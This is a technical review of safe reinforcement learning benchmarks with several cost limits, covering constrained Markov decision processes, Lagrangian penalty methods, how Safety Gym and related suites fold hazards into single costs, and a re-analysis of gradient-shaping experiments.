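# Benchmark results on safe reinforcement learning with several cost limits

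## Constrained reinforcement learning and its benchmark environments

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each time step the agent observes its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward, which is high when the action helps with the task. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. In current work the policy is usually a neural network that turns an observation into a probability distribution over actions, and training adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward. The agent acts in episodes, each of which runs for a set number of steps before the environment resets to a fresh starting state.

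A delivery robot that earns reward only for speed has no reason to slow down near people. In safe reinforcement learning, the environment therefore also returns a cost for unsafe behaviour at each step, separate from the reward. In the simplest design, the cost is 1 on a step where the agent does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. The cost limit, which some papers call a "budget" or "threshold", is the largest expected total cost per episode that the designer will accept. Many training methods handle a single limit, but practical systems tend to have several. In *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) give the example of a self-driving car, which must avoid collisions, stay on the road and keep to the speed limit all at once. Researchers test whether an algorithm can meet several limits at once mostly on a small family of simulated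 robots.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed as the common framework for this kind of safety research. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a probability for each move from one state to another given the action taken. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds k cost functions, c_1 to c_k, and k limits, d_1 to d_k. Let J_r(π) stand for the expected total reward of an episode under the policy π, and J_ci(π) for the expected total of cost i. The problem is then:

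maximise J_r(π) subject to J_ci(π) ≤ d_i for every i = 1, …, k

The policies that meet all k inequalities form the feasible set, and the solution is the policy in that set with the highest reward. Ray and colleagues also put the limits before reward in their scoring rule, which ranks every agent that breaks a limit below every agent that keeps it. The feasible set can be empty, since two limits that are each attainable alone may be unattainable together. Convergence proofs generally assume that some policy meets all the limits, as Yao and colleagues do.

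Because J_ci is an expectation, the limit binds an average over episodes and leaves single episodes free. Under a limit of 25, a policy that incurs no cost in half of its episodes and a cost of 50 in the other half is feasible. Stricter versions exist. A designer can cap the probability that an episode's total exceeds some level, or cap the average over the worst few per cent of episodes, or set a separate limit at every state. The benchmark results that most papers publish use the plain average. (Theoretical treatments often discount later steps, multiplying the cost at step t by γ^t for some γ below 1, but the tables normally give undiscounted episode totals.)

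### One limit, two limits and the normalised worst cost

In the experiments of Ray and colleagues, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25, or an average of 0.025 per step. With a cost of either 0 or 1 at each step, the robot may spend 2.5 per cent of its time, on average, doing something unsafe. The experimenters chose this limit themselves, and it does not follow from the physics of the simulation.

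A task can also have a second cost limit. For example, a robot may have to cross a room that contains danger zones and fragile vases. The designer allows at most an expected 25 steps per episode inside the zones and 10 in contact with a vase. Policy A averages 15 steps in the zones and 18 in contact with a vase, so it meets the first limit but breaks the second. Policy B averages 24 and 9, so it meets both, though it spends more time in the danger zones than A does. Both policies have a total cost of 33, so a single limit on the sum would not distinguish them.

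To compare policies under several limits, Yao and colleagues divide each cost by its own limit and report the largest of the ratios:

normalised worst cost = max over i of J_ci(π) / d_i

For policy A the ratios are 15/25 = 0.6 and 18/10 = 1.8, so the maximum is 1.8. For policy B they are 0.96 and 0.9, so the maximum is 0.96. A maximum of at most 1 means the policy meets every limit. Dividing by the limits puts costs with different limits on one scale, and taking the maximum keeps a wide margin on one cost from offsetting an excess on another. However, a value of 1.8 does not show which limit the policy broke, or whether it broke one or all of them, and the ratio is undefined for a limit of zero.

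Joint satisfaction means that a single trained policy meets all its limits. The network's starting weights, the actions the agent tries and the layout of each room all come from a random number generator, and the seed is the number that fixes this randomness for a training run. The same algorithm with a different seed produces a different policy, so researchers repeat each experiment over several seeds (three for Ray and colleagues, five for Yao and colleagues) and publish averages. Suppose one run ends with cost-to-limit ratios of 0.5 and 1.4 for its two costs, and another ends with 1.4 and 0.5. Each ratio averages 0.95, so both limits appear to hold even though neither policy meets both. Taking the maximum within each run before averaging gives 1.4, which shows that a limit was exceeded in each run.

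### Why limits and not a fixed penalty

Instead of setting cost limits, a designer could subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward, so that the agent maximises J_r − βJ_c for some weight β. Ray and colleagues object that the designer must then translate a safety requirement into a value for β, and that there is no invertible map between the two that can be checked before training. A weight that is too small leaves the agent unsafe, while one that is too large may stop it from learning the task.

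A made-up example shows the difficulty. In each episode, a robot can take a fast route that earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 60, take a careful route that earns 6 at a cost of 20, or stand still, which earns nothing and costs nothing. With a cost weight of β = 0.05, the fast route scores 7 and the careful one 5, so training favours the fast route. With β = 0.4, the routes score −14 and −2, so standing still is best with a score of 0. The careful route scores highest only when β is between 0.1 and 0.3. The designer can't work out this range from the requirement "at most 25 per episode", because the range depends on the rewards and costs of routes the agent hasn't discovered yet. Doubling every reward would change the range to between 0.2 and 0.6, even though the requirement stays the same.

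Ray and colleagues add that a fixed penalty weight that yields a safe policy at the end of training does not guarantee safe behaviour during training, which matters if the robot trains in the real world. They also note that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing cost further makes the system no safer in any useful sense. A limit expresses this directly, whereas a fixed penalty still applies to every unit of cost below that point.

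A standing criticism of constrained reinforcement learning is that somebody still has to write the cost functions, and a hazard the designer forgot has a cost of zero. On this view, constraints move the problem of specifying good behaviour without solving it. Ray and colleagues reply that cost functions, like reward functions, can come from human judgements. They also conjecture that prohibitions transfer better between tasks, since "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. The argument that a limit is easier to state and check than a penalty weight does not depend on this conjecture, but it does assume that a good measure of harm is already available.

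### The Lagrange multiplier

Many of the methods in this literature keep the idea of a penalty and let training find the weight. The weight is a Lagrange multiplier, λ_i, with one for each cost. Training maximises the following quantity over policies while minimising it over multipliers, which may not fall below zero:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − Σ λ_i (J_ci(π) − d_i)

Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, explain why this enforces the limits. If a policy breaks limit i, the bracket is positive and increasing λ_i lowers L without bound, so that policy cannot be the maximum. If the policy meets the limit, L is lowest when λ_i = 0 or the bracket is zero, which leaves only the reward. In practice the algorithm alternates between improving the policy under the current multipliers and updating each multiplier with λ_i ← max(0, λ_i + η(J_ci − d_i)), where η is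 a step size. With η = 0.01 and a limit of 25, a measured cost of 45 raises the multiplier by 0.2, and a cost of 15 lowers it by 0.1. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, warn that a large step size makes training oscillate and a small one slows it down, and that a high starting multiplier makes early exploration safer but may interfere with the task.

In the three-route case, a multiplier that starts at zero rises to about 0.1, where the fast and careful routes score the same, and then stays near that value. The best policy under the limit takes the fast route in one episode out of eight and the careful route in the rest. Its average cost is exactly 25, which meets the limit even though each fast episode costs 60.

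### The main benchmark environments

OpenAI's Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues introduced in 2019, set the pattern for later benchmarks. It runs on the MuJoCo physics simulator and has three robots: Point, which turns and drives on a flat plane; Car, which has two independently driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. The robot moves to a marked spot (the Goal task), presses whichever button lights up (Button) or shoves a box to a target (Push). It must avoid hazards, which are circles on the floor, as well as vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Each pairing of robot and task has three levels of difficulty. The lowest contains nothing unsafe, which leaves 18 environments for testing constraints. The layout changes at random before every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a path. Safety Gym provides a separate cost for each kind of unsafe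 element, and the experimenter sets the limits. Ray and colleagues merged the costs into one for their own experiments.

Gronauer (2022) built *Bullet-Safety-Gym* at the Technical University of Munich as a free alternative when most such frameworks depended on MuJoCo, which was still proprietary. Four robots (Ball, Car, Drone and the four-legged Ant) and four tasks make 16 environments. In Circle, the robot earns reward for moving fast along a circular track and incurs cost for leaving a safe strip. In Gather, it collects apples and avoids bombs. Reach resembles Safety Gym's Goal task, and Run is a sprint between two boundaries with an added cost for going too fast. Each environment has one cost and one limit. Gronauer evaluates a policy only after training has finished, reasoning that engineers would train in simulation first and then move the finished policy to a real machine. Safety Gym's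 protocol also records the average cost over all of training.

Safety-Gymnasium is the successor to Safety Gym, which Ji and colleagues rebuilt in 2023 because the software linking it to MuJoCo had not been updated since 2021. They kept Point, Car and Doggo, added Ant and a model racing car, and extended the tasks to include running, circling, camera-only input and a pair of robot hands that throw and catch a ball. They also added velocity tasks, which reward a robot for moving forward quickly but assign a cost of 1 to every step in which its speed exceeds a threshold. The suite comes with SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms that uses the same cost limit of 25 throughout. Its main tables give each cost as a ratio to that limit, as Gronauer's do, so a value above 1 means the cost exceeded the limit.

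In Safe multi-agent MuJoCo, a benchmark from Gu and colleagues, several agents each control part of one robot's body. Ant's eight joints are split between two agents with four joints each ("2x4") or among four agents with two each ("4x2"). The agents share a single reward and have to coordinate to walk, but the formal model gives each agent its own costs and limits. Ant walks down a corridor with angled walls and incurs a cost of 1 whenever it comes within 1.8 metres of a wall or topples over. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, incurs the same cost when it is less than 9 metres from a moving obstacle.

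Safety-Gymnasium adopted the bodies divided among agents and replaced the walls and obstacles with its speed rule. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) still uses this version, training on Ant in both divisions, with speed thresholds of 2.522 and 2.418, and on a HalfCheetah shared by two agents, with a threshold of 3.227. A step incurs a cost when the speed exceeds the threshold, and the cost limit is the number of such steps allowed per episode on average.

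## How the benchmarks turn several hazards into one or more costs

Experimenters take several arithmetic steps to turn unsafe events, such as a robot colliding with a vase, into the cost in a published table. In one of these steps, most experimenters combine the different kinds of unsafe event into a single number, so the table can't show whether the robot would have met a separate limit on each kind.

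### From event to score in Safety Gym

Safety Gym has five kinds of unsafe element. Hazards have no physical substance, so a robot can drive through them. Vases move when the robot pushes them, but pillars do not. Gremlins travel quickly along their own paths, and a wrong button is easy to mistake for the right one. The experimenter chooses how many of each kind to put in a room and whether contact with that kind counts as unsafe. At every step, the software returns a separate cost for each kind that counts, plus an aggregate. The aggregate is either the sum of the separate costs or an indicator that is 1 if any of them is above zero and 0 otherwise.

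Suppose a robot on the Button task drives into a hazard and touches a gremlin on the same step. The costs for hazards and gremlins are both 1 and the cost for wrong buttons is 0, so the sum is 2 and the indicator is 1. Ray and colleagues used the indicator in their 2019 experiments to "fold all safety requirements into a single constraint". Their code adds up the indicator over the 1,000 steps of an episode, averages the totals over episodes and compares the result with the limit of 25.

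To combine results from many tasks, they then turn each average cost J_c into a normalised violation:

max(0, J_c − 25) / (J_PPO − 25)

J_PPO is the cost of a policy trained on the same task without regard to cost, using a standard algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). If J_PPO is 125, a policy with a cost of 45 gets a violation of 0.2 and a policy with a cost of 15 gets 0. The published figure is the average violation over tasks and seeds, and it does not use the separate costs for hazards, gremlins and buttons.

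Folding affects some of the standard tasks more than others. At level 1, Goal and Push count only hazards as unsafe. Each room also contains a vase or a pillar, which the robot can hit at no cost. Level 2 adds a cost for vases in Goal and for pillars in Push. Both levels of Button count hazards, gremlins and wrong buttons. Each level of each task has a version for each of three robots, so six tasks have one kind of unsafe event, six have two and six have three. For researchers with little computing power, Ray and colleagues recommend a smaller set of six tasks, four of which count only hazards.

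### What a single total hides

The effect of combining hazards into one cost is clearest in a hypothetical task that counts all five kinds, which no standard task does. Suppose the designer would accept an average of 10 unsafe steps per episode for each kind, and no step involves more than one kind. The table gives the average number of unsafe steps per episode for three policies.

| Policy | Hazards | Vases | Pillars | Wrong buttons | Gremlins | Folded cost | Normalised worst cost |
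|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 2.5 |
| E | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 45 | 0.9 |

Under a folded limit of 25, policies C and D both pass with the same score, although D hits gremlins two and a half times as often as the designer would accept. Policy E fails the folded limit even though it meets all five separate limits. Folding can therefore make a policy look better or worse than separate limits would.

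The indicator also counts simultaneous events as one. If a robot spends 25 steps inside a hazard and touches a vase on every step, its two separate costs are 25 each and sum to 50, but the indicator total is 25. The total would be the same if the robot never touched a vase. So once the robot is inside a hazard, hitting a vase adds nothing to its cost, and training gives it no reason to steer around the vase. With five kinds of element, an indicator total of 25 could represent as many as 125 separate contacts.

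Using the sum would fix the problem with double contact, but an agent could still offset one more step against a vase with one fewer step in a hazard, even if the designer considers one worse than the other. In arguing for measuring average cost over the whole of training, Ray and colleagues write that equal sums of cost typically correspond to equal amounts of safety risk. That assumption is reasonable for a task whose only cost is for hazards, but much harder to defend for one that mixes these floor markings with fragile objects and moving ones.

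A folded cost does still carry some information about the separate ones. For costs of 0 or 1, the averages obey

max over i of J_ci ≤ J_indicator ≤ J_c1 + … + J_ck

A policy with an indicator total of at most 25 therefore has a cost of at most 25 for every kind. A designer who wants to guarantee several separate limits can set the folded limit to the smallest of them, but this is stricter than the separate limits require. In the invented task, the folded limit would be 10, which C far exceeds, whereas the five separate limits together allow up to 50 unsafe steps.

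Safety Gym's separate costs each cover a kind of element, not an individual object, so ten vases share one cost. That cost doesn't show whether 25 steps of contact involved one vase or ten.

### Safety-Gymnasium and its baselines

The formal model in the Safety-Gymnasium paper allows any number of costs, each with its own limit, but Ji and colleagues use one cost and one limit in their experiments. The main results cover 46 single-robot tasks, with one reward, one cost and a limit of 25 for each task and algorithm. The training settings for PPO-Lag, which is PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, also have one cost limit, along with one starting value for the multiplier (0.001) and one step size (0.035).

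Many of these tasks have only one kind of unsafe event, so there is nothing to combine into a single cost. The six velocity tasks have only the speed rule, and the Circle tasks have only a cost for leaving a safe area. If the other tasks count the same elements as their Safety Gym originals, 20 of the 46 tasks involve more than one kind of unsafe event: both levels of Button and the second levels of Goal and Push, each with five robots.

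The tasks for the two robot hands show how several hazards can be combined in the definition of one cost. In Safety Joint, the cost is 1 when one joint of the forefinger bends outside the range from −10° to 10°. Safety Finger keeps that rule and adds two more joints, each of which must stay between 22.5° and 67.5°. Its formula joins the three rules with "or", so the cost is 1 whether one joint is out of range or all three are. The formula has no separate costs that an experimenter could limit.

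The software's documentation also uses a single cost. The sample program on Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* page keeps one running total for reward and one for cost. OmniSafe, a separate library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, connects to these environments through an interface that returns a reward and one cost at each step, according to its *Safety Gymnasium Environment* page. The baseline results on OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* page cover 20 algorithms on 14 tasks, with one cost per task and a limit of 25 throughout. Four of the algorithms ignore costs, and the other 16 train against that limit.

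Because the limit stays at 25, algorithms must remove a larger share of unsafe steps when a level has more hazards and vases. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page, the first level of the Goal task has 8 hazards and 1 vase, and the second has 10 of each. In Ji and colleagues' results, PPO without any limit has an average cost of 48.2 with the Point robot on the first level and 159.3 on the second. To reach 25, an algorithm must remove about half of the unsafe steps on the first level and about 84 per cent on the second. The single total doesn't show how much of the increase comes from the two extra hazards and how much from the vases, or whether an algorithm that fails on the second level is failing to avoid hazards, vases or both.

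### Tasks with two and three limits

Yao and colleagues needed separate limits in order to study how constraints interact, and the existing suites did not supply them. Of the tasks they started from, they write that "the original environment only provides single-dimensional cost information". They added two costs of their own, both based on the robot's speed v:

- the high-speed cost is 1 when v is above an upper threshold, and 0 otherwise
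- the low-speed cost is 1 when v is below a lower threshold, and 0 otherwise

The third cost is for crossing a boundary or colliding with an obstacle. Tasks ending in "-v2" have the boundary or collision cost and the high-speed cost, each with its own limit. Tasks ending in "-v3" have all three costs. The Ball, Car and Drone robots run the Circle task from Bullet-Safety-Gym, and Point and Car run the Goal task from Safety-Gymnasium. Each of these five pairs of robot and task has both versions, for a total of ten tasks.

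Yao and colleagues chose the costs based on how they expected them to interact. A fast robot is more likely to overshoot a boundary or hit something, so slowing down should help with both limits in a "-v2" task. They expect these constraints to be redundant, meaning that their gradients push the policy in nearly the same direction. The high-speed and low-speed limits should conflict, since one pushes the robot to slow down and the other to speed up. These are expectations about training, and the gradients change as the policy changes. A robot can still avoid both speed costs by keeping its speed between the thresholds.

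The low-speed cost also prevents an algorithm from satisfying its limits by learning to do nothing. In a task whose only cost is for entering hazards, a robot that stands still in a clear spot earns no reward but meets its limit. In a "-v3" task, the same robot incurs the low-speed cost on every step. This makes joint satisfaction a more demanding test than it is under a folded collision cost.

Yao and colleagues added speed limits alongside the boundary or collision cost but kept that cost as one signal, so none of the ten tasks has, for example, one limit for hazards and another for vases. To test larger numbers of constraints, they added new costs to the Ball robot's Circle task, with speed thresholds and boundary positions similar to the existing ones. This tests whether an algorithm can handle more limits, but it is weaker evidence about whether it can handle more kinds of danger, since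 a policy that respects one boundary will usually come close to respecting another just beside it.

### GUARD and other environments

Adding more kinds of hazard does not by itself produce tasks with several limits. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) extends Safety Gym's five kinds of unsafe element to eight by adding floating hazards, "ghosts" and floating ghosts. A ghost is a danger zone that drifts towards the robot when far away and stops once it is close. *GUARD*'s formal model, like that of Safety-Gymnasium, has m costs with a limit on each, and users can build rooms that mix the eight kinds.

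GUARD's 72 ready-made tasks do not mix hazards and ghosts. They combine nine robots, four task types and two kinds of danger, and every room contains either eight hazards or eight ghosts. Each task name, such as "Goal_Point_8Hazards", includes one number and one kind of danger. Zhao and colleagues published results for 45 of the tasks, 36 with hazards and 9 with ghosts, each with a single cost averaged over two seeds. Comparing a hazard task with its ghost version shows how an algorithm performs when the danger moves, but not whether one policy would keep within separate limits on hazards and ghosts in the same room.

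Zhao and colleagues set GUARD's cost limit to zero, which is unusual. Costs can't be negative, so a total of zero means that every separate cost is zero, and a folded limit accepts exactly the same policies as separate limits would. But algorithms rarely reach zero. In the nine Goal tasks with hazards, the lowest average cost for any algorithm was 0.2 per episode, with the drone, and most were well above 1. When every policy exceeds the limit, the comparison depends on how far each one exceeds it, and a single total again obscures which danger was responsible if there is more than one.

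The software project PowerZoo includes tasks in running power systems. The formula on its *Reward and Cost Split* page gives each cost k its own limit d_k, but the accompanying text describes a single discounted cost that must stay below a budget. The formula alone doesn't show that experiments use several costs, because the Safety-Gymnasium and GUARD papers also have such formulas and their published experiments use one cost. PowerZoo would be evidence on meeting several limits at once only where a baseline reports several costs, each against its own limit.

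MASA, a toolkit for safe reinforcement learning, combines different kinds of unsafe events into one cost by design. The environment gives each state a set of labels, which can include one for each unsafe event taking place. As MASA's *Cost Function* page explains, a cost function then turns the whole set into one number. This is more flexible than Safety Gym's aggregate, since the designer could make a state with two unsafe labels cost 1, 2 or 10. With Safety Gym's indicator, a second simultaneous contact adds no cost, but a MASA designer could avoid this by giving the worst combinations a higher cost. The standard constraint on MASA's *Constrained Markov Decision Process (CMDP)* page still compares one running total with one budget. It checks each episode separately, so a low-cost episode can't offset a high-cost one, but fewer events of one kind can still offset more of another within an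 episode.

### How much of the evidence concerns several limits

For each published baseline, the table shows how many tasks have results, how many of those tasks involve more than one kind of unsafe event, and how many limits a policy had to meet. The second figure for Ji and colleagues and for OmniSafe is based on the assumption that the tasks count the same elements as their Safety Gym originals.

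| Results | Tasks | Tasks with more than one kind of event | Limits per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues, Safety Gym | 18 | 12 | 1 |
| Ji and colleagues, single robots | 46 | 20 | 1 |
| OmniSafe | 14 | 6 | 1 |
| Zhao and colleagues, GUARD | 45 | 0 | 1 |
| Yao and colleagues | 10 | 10 | 2 or 3 |

The rows overlap, since all 14 of OmniSafe's tasks are also among Ji and colleagues' 46. The 16 tasks of Bullet-Safety-Gym, with one cost and one limit each, would add another row of the same kind. Among these suites, only the ten tasks from Yao and colleagues test separate limits, and they had to modify the environments to build them. The number of papers that report results on Safety Gym or Safety-Gymnasium therefore doesn't show how much evidence there is on satisfying several limits at once. A paper's formal model isn't a reliable guide either, because papers often define m costs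 but report results for only one.

This conclusion applies only to the standard tasks and baselines. Other work addresses several limits. Yao and colleagues cite an earlier trust-region method for multiple constraints, and researchers can build tasks with separate limits from Safety Gym's own signals. The single-limit results are still partly informative because, by the inequality above, a policy that meets a folded limit of 25 also meets a limit of 25 on each kind of event. They don't show whether the policy would meet a tighter limit on one kind of event, or whether the algorithm can adjust several multipliers at once without breaking one limit to satisfy another.

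Anyone who has kept the trained Safety Gym policies could close part of the gap without further training. The environment already returns a cost for each kind of unsafe element, so they could run the policies again, record the separate costs and publish the breakdown, showing which kinds of event make up each combined total. Testing how well the algorithms handle separate limits would still require new training runs with a limit on each cost.

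## Penalty methods with several cost limits

A Lagrangian method with several cost limits has one multiplier for each limit. At every update, the gradients of the reward and of all the costs affect the same network weights, so the designer has to decide how to combine them. Yao and colleagues set out four rules for combining them and compared the rules in 2023 on their ten tasks with two or three separate limits. Their experiments remain the main comparison of the rules, although later studies of multiplier settings give reasons to be careful with the ranking.

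### Four rules for combining cost gradients

The gradient of a quantity lists how fast it changes as each weight of the policy network increases. If θ stands for the weights and α for the learning rate, one update is:

θ ← θ + α (∇J_r − Σ w_i λ_i ∇J_ci)

The term ∇J_r raises the reward, and each ∇J_ci, because of the minus sign, lowers a cost. The multiplier λ_i carries over from one update to the next and rises while the policy breaks limit i. The factor w_i comes from the combining rule, which sets it afresh at each update. With N costs, the rules are:

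- **Adding:** w_i = 1 for every cost, which gives the ordinary gradient of the Lagrangian.
- **Random choice:** w_i = 1 for one cost drawn at random and 0 for the rest.
- **Most violated:** w_i = 1 for the cost with the largest excess J_ci − d_i and 0 for the rest.
- **Gradient shaping (GradS):** the rule discards gradients that are too similar or too opposed to one another, then draws one of those that remain.

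The most-violated rule compares the amounts by which costs exceed their limits, whereas the normalised worst cost compares the ratios of costs to limits, so the two can identify different costs as the worst. Suppose a policy has a vase cost of 18 against a limit of 10 and a hazard cost of 112 against a limit of 100. The rule selects the hazard cost because its excess is larger (12, compared with 8 for vases), but the score depends on the vase cost because its ratio is larger (1.8, compared with 1.12 for hazards).

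Random choice is an adaptation of constraint-rectified policy optimisation, a method without multipliers that Xu, Liang and Lan introduced in *CRPO* (2020). The original method estimates every cost before each update. If no cost exceeds its limit by more than a small tolerance, it takes a step that aims only to raise the reward. Otherwise it takes a step that aims only to lower one of the costs that are too high. Yao and colleagues converted this into a Lagrangian version to make the comparison fair. Their version includes the reward gradient in every update and draws from all N costs, including those already within their limits. If a policy breaks only one of three limits, the original method works on that cost alone until the policy meets the limit, while the Lagrangian version picks it one time in three. Poor results for the Lagrangian version are therefore weak evidence about the original,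 and the convergence proof that Xu and colleagues give for the original does not automatically extend to the Lagrangian version.

### How GradS works

GradS measures how far two gradients agree by their cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The value is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are exactly opposed. The designer sets two thresholds. A similarity of κ or more makes two constraints redundant, and a similarity of −σ or less makes them conflicting. Each update then has four steps:

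1. Compute the gradient of every cost and put the costs in random order.
2. Start a candidate set G with the gradient of the cost that comes first.
3. Go through the other costs in order. Add a cost's gradient to G only if its similarity to every gradient already in G lies between −σ and κ.
4. Draw one gradient from G at random and multiply it by its multiplier and by |G|/N, where |G| is the number of gradients in the set.

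A small invented case shows the differences between the rules. A policy has only two weights, every multiplier is 1, and the thresholds are κ = 0.9 and σ = 0.5. The three cost gradients each have length 1:

- high speed: (1, 0)
- boundary: (0.96, 0.28)
- low speed: (−0.6, 0.8)

High speed and boundary have a similarity of 0.96, so they are redundant. High speed and low speed have a similarity of −0.6, so they conflict. Boundary and low speed have a similarity of −0.35, which is inside the thresholds.

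If high speed comes first in the random order, GradS rejects the other two costs and returns a third of the high-speed gradient, (0.33, 0). If boundary or low speed comes first, the set contains both of them, and GradS returns two-thirds of one of their gradients, either (0.64, 0.19) or (−0.4, 0.53). GradS shuffles the costs each time because the result depends on their order.

The table gives, for each rule, the average combined gradient and the change in each cost per unit of learning rate for a small step against that gradient. These values leave out the reward and apply when the limit on low speed is the most violated.

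| Rule | Average gradient | High speed | Boundary | Low speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | (1.36, 1.08) | −1.36 | −1.61 | −0.05 |
| Random choice | (0.45, 0.36) | −0.45 | −0.54 | −0.02 |
| Most violated | (−0.60, 0.80) | +0.60 | +0.35 | −1.00 |
| GradS | (0.19, 0.24) | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.08 |

When the gradients are added, the two redundant ones reinforce each other and leave the low-speed gradient with little effect, even though the low-speed limit is the most violated. The most-violated rule lowers the low-speed cost quickly but raises the other two. GradS takes the smallest step and spreads it more evenly. Its reduction in the low-speed cost is about 40 per cent of its reduction in the high-speed cost, compared with less than 4 per cent for adding.

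The small step is a general feature of GradS. For given multipliers, the average gradient under random choice is the sum of all the weighted cost gradients divided by N. Under GradS, the sum includes only the candidate set but is still divided by N. So on average GradS never gives a cost more weight than random choice does, and it gives less weight to any cost that it sometimes discards. The multipliers can compensate by rising further, but that takes time.

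GradS also doesn't check which limits the policy is breaking. Suppose a policy breaks the boundary limit but has met the high-speed limit for so long that the high-speed multiplier has fallen to zero. When high speed comes first in the order, GradS discards the boundary gradient as redundant. If it then draws the high-speed gradient, it multiplies that gradient by zero, and the update does nothing to reduce any cost. Because GradS shuffles the order, this happens only on some updates.

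Yao and colleagues prove a weak convergence result for GradS. They make the usual assumption that some policy meets all the limits, and they also assume that no cost gradient is longer than a constant G (not the candidate set). Their upper bound on the average squared length of the shaped gradient has three terms. The first shrinks as training goes on, the second shrinks with the learning rate, and the third is G² times the average number of gradients that GradS discards per update. If GradS discards at least one gradient per update on average, the bound is at least G², which, multipliers aside, is no tighter than what the assumption about G already guarantees. The proof covers only the size of the cost gradient, so it doesn't establish that the final policy meets its limits.

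### Too much caution and getting stuck

Yao and colleagues say that redundant constraints make an agent too cautious because training counts nearly the same danger more than once. In the extreme case, an experimenter enters one cost twice. Both multipliers rise by the same amount at each update, so the total weight on the cost grows twice as fast. This has the same effect as doubling both the step size and the starting multiplier.

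The excess weight can build up much faster than it disappears, because a cost can't fall below zero. With a limit of 25 and a step size of 0.01, a multiplier can fall by at most 0.25 per update, while a cost of 225 raises it by 2. An agent that begins training with high costs can therefore spend a long time under a penalty heavier than its limits require, and give up reward it could have earned within those limits.

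Conflicting constraints cause a different failure, in which the agent stays near its initial behaviour. Early in training, a robot's speed is erratic, and it may break both the high-speed and low-speed limits in the same episode, which raises both multipliers. If the two cost gradients are nearly opposite, their weighted contributions cancel, neither cost falls, and the multipliers keep rising. The weight on the reward stays at 1, so the reward has less and less influence. A change in behaviour that lowers one speed cost now incurs a large penalty for raising the other, and the next update pushes the policy back. Yao and colleagues describe this as a local optimum around the starting point.

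They also concede that neither kind of constraint is harmful in principle, and that averaging the gradients should lead to the best policy that meets the limits. The failures come from the path training takes. It is therefore unclear whether fixing them requires a better combining rule, or whether slower multiplier updates, a different starting value or longer training would work as well.

### The experiments of 2023

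Yao and colleagues added multipliers to four standard algorithms. PPO and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) learn only from episodes collected with the current policy. Soft actor-critic (SAC) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) also reuse data from earlier policies. Yao and colleagues tested all four on the six Circle tasks (Ball, Car and Drone, each with two limits and with three), giving 24 combinations of algorithm and task. They used only PPO on the four Goal tasks, because the other algorithms performed poorly on the original single-cost versions. Each published figure is an average over 20 episodes and five seeds.

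The table shows the number of pairs in which the average normalised worst cost was at most 1. The numbers in brackets also include pairs in which it exceeded 1 by up to 5 per cent.

| Rule | Circle, two limits (12 pairs) | Circle, three limits (12 pairs) | Goal, two or three limits (4 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 7 (10) | 0 (2) | 1 (2) |
| Random choice | 2 (2) | 1 (1) | 0 (1) |
| Most violated | 5 (6) | 1 (2) | 0 (0) |
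| GradS | 5 (8) | 8 (11) | 2 (3) |

GradS's advantage is clearest with three limits. On Ball-Circle and Car-Circle, it kept the normalised worst cost at or below 1 in 6 of 8 pairs, compared with 0 of 8 for adding and 1 of 8 for each of the other rules. On Drone-Circle, it did so in 2 of 4 pairs and narrowly missed in the other two, at 1.01 and 1.05. With the 5 per cent allowance, GradS meets the limit in 11 of the 12 pairs, and no other rule does so in more than 2.

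With two limits, adding met them more often than GradS did, with or without the allowance. These counts use averages over seeds, and an average of at most 1 does not mean every run met its limits.

Each cell below gives the average reward over the four algorithms and then the average normalised worst cost, both recalculated from the individual entries.

| Task | Adding | Random choice | Most violated | GradS |
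|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle, two limits | 237.6 / 1.03 | 279.5 / 2.21 | 250.6 / 1.16 | 250.1 / 1.10 |
| Car-Circle, two limits | 141.8 / 2.05 | 220.9 / 1.76 | 156.8 / 1.01 | 216.7 / 1.11 |
| Drone-Circle, two limits | 230.3 / 0.84 | 425.4 / 2.21 | 242.3 / 0.84 | 367.4 / 0.92 |
| Ball-Circle, three limits | 164.3 / 1.68 | 696.3 / 2.92 | 98.9 / 1.81 | 293.1 / 0.77 |
| Car-Circle, three limits | 22.3 / 2.94 | 213.0 / 1.46 | 4.7 / 2.73 | 197.4 / 0.72 |
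| Drone-Circle, three limits | 311.8 / 1.75 | 633.5 / 3.06 | 314.3 / 1.70 | 551.2 / 1.01 |

Eight of the averages that Yao and colleagues print do not match the entries above them, so the averages had to be recalculated. The largest discrepancy is in the reward for random choice on Ball-Circle with three limits, which they give as 503.8 when the entries average 696.3. They give the reward for the most-violated rule on Ball-Circle with two limits as 200.61, which should be 250.61. On the Goal tasks with two limits, the printed reward for adding, 1.72, is the sum of the two entries and not their average. Some individual entries also look like copying errors. On Car-Goal with three limits, for example, the rewards for GradS (2.22 ± 5.20) and adding (−2.22 ± 5.20) differ only in sign. These problems do not change the broad pattern, but they make small differences less reliable.

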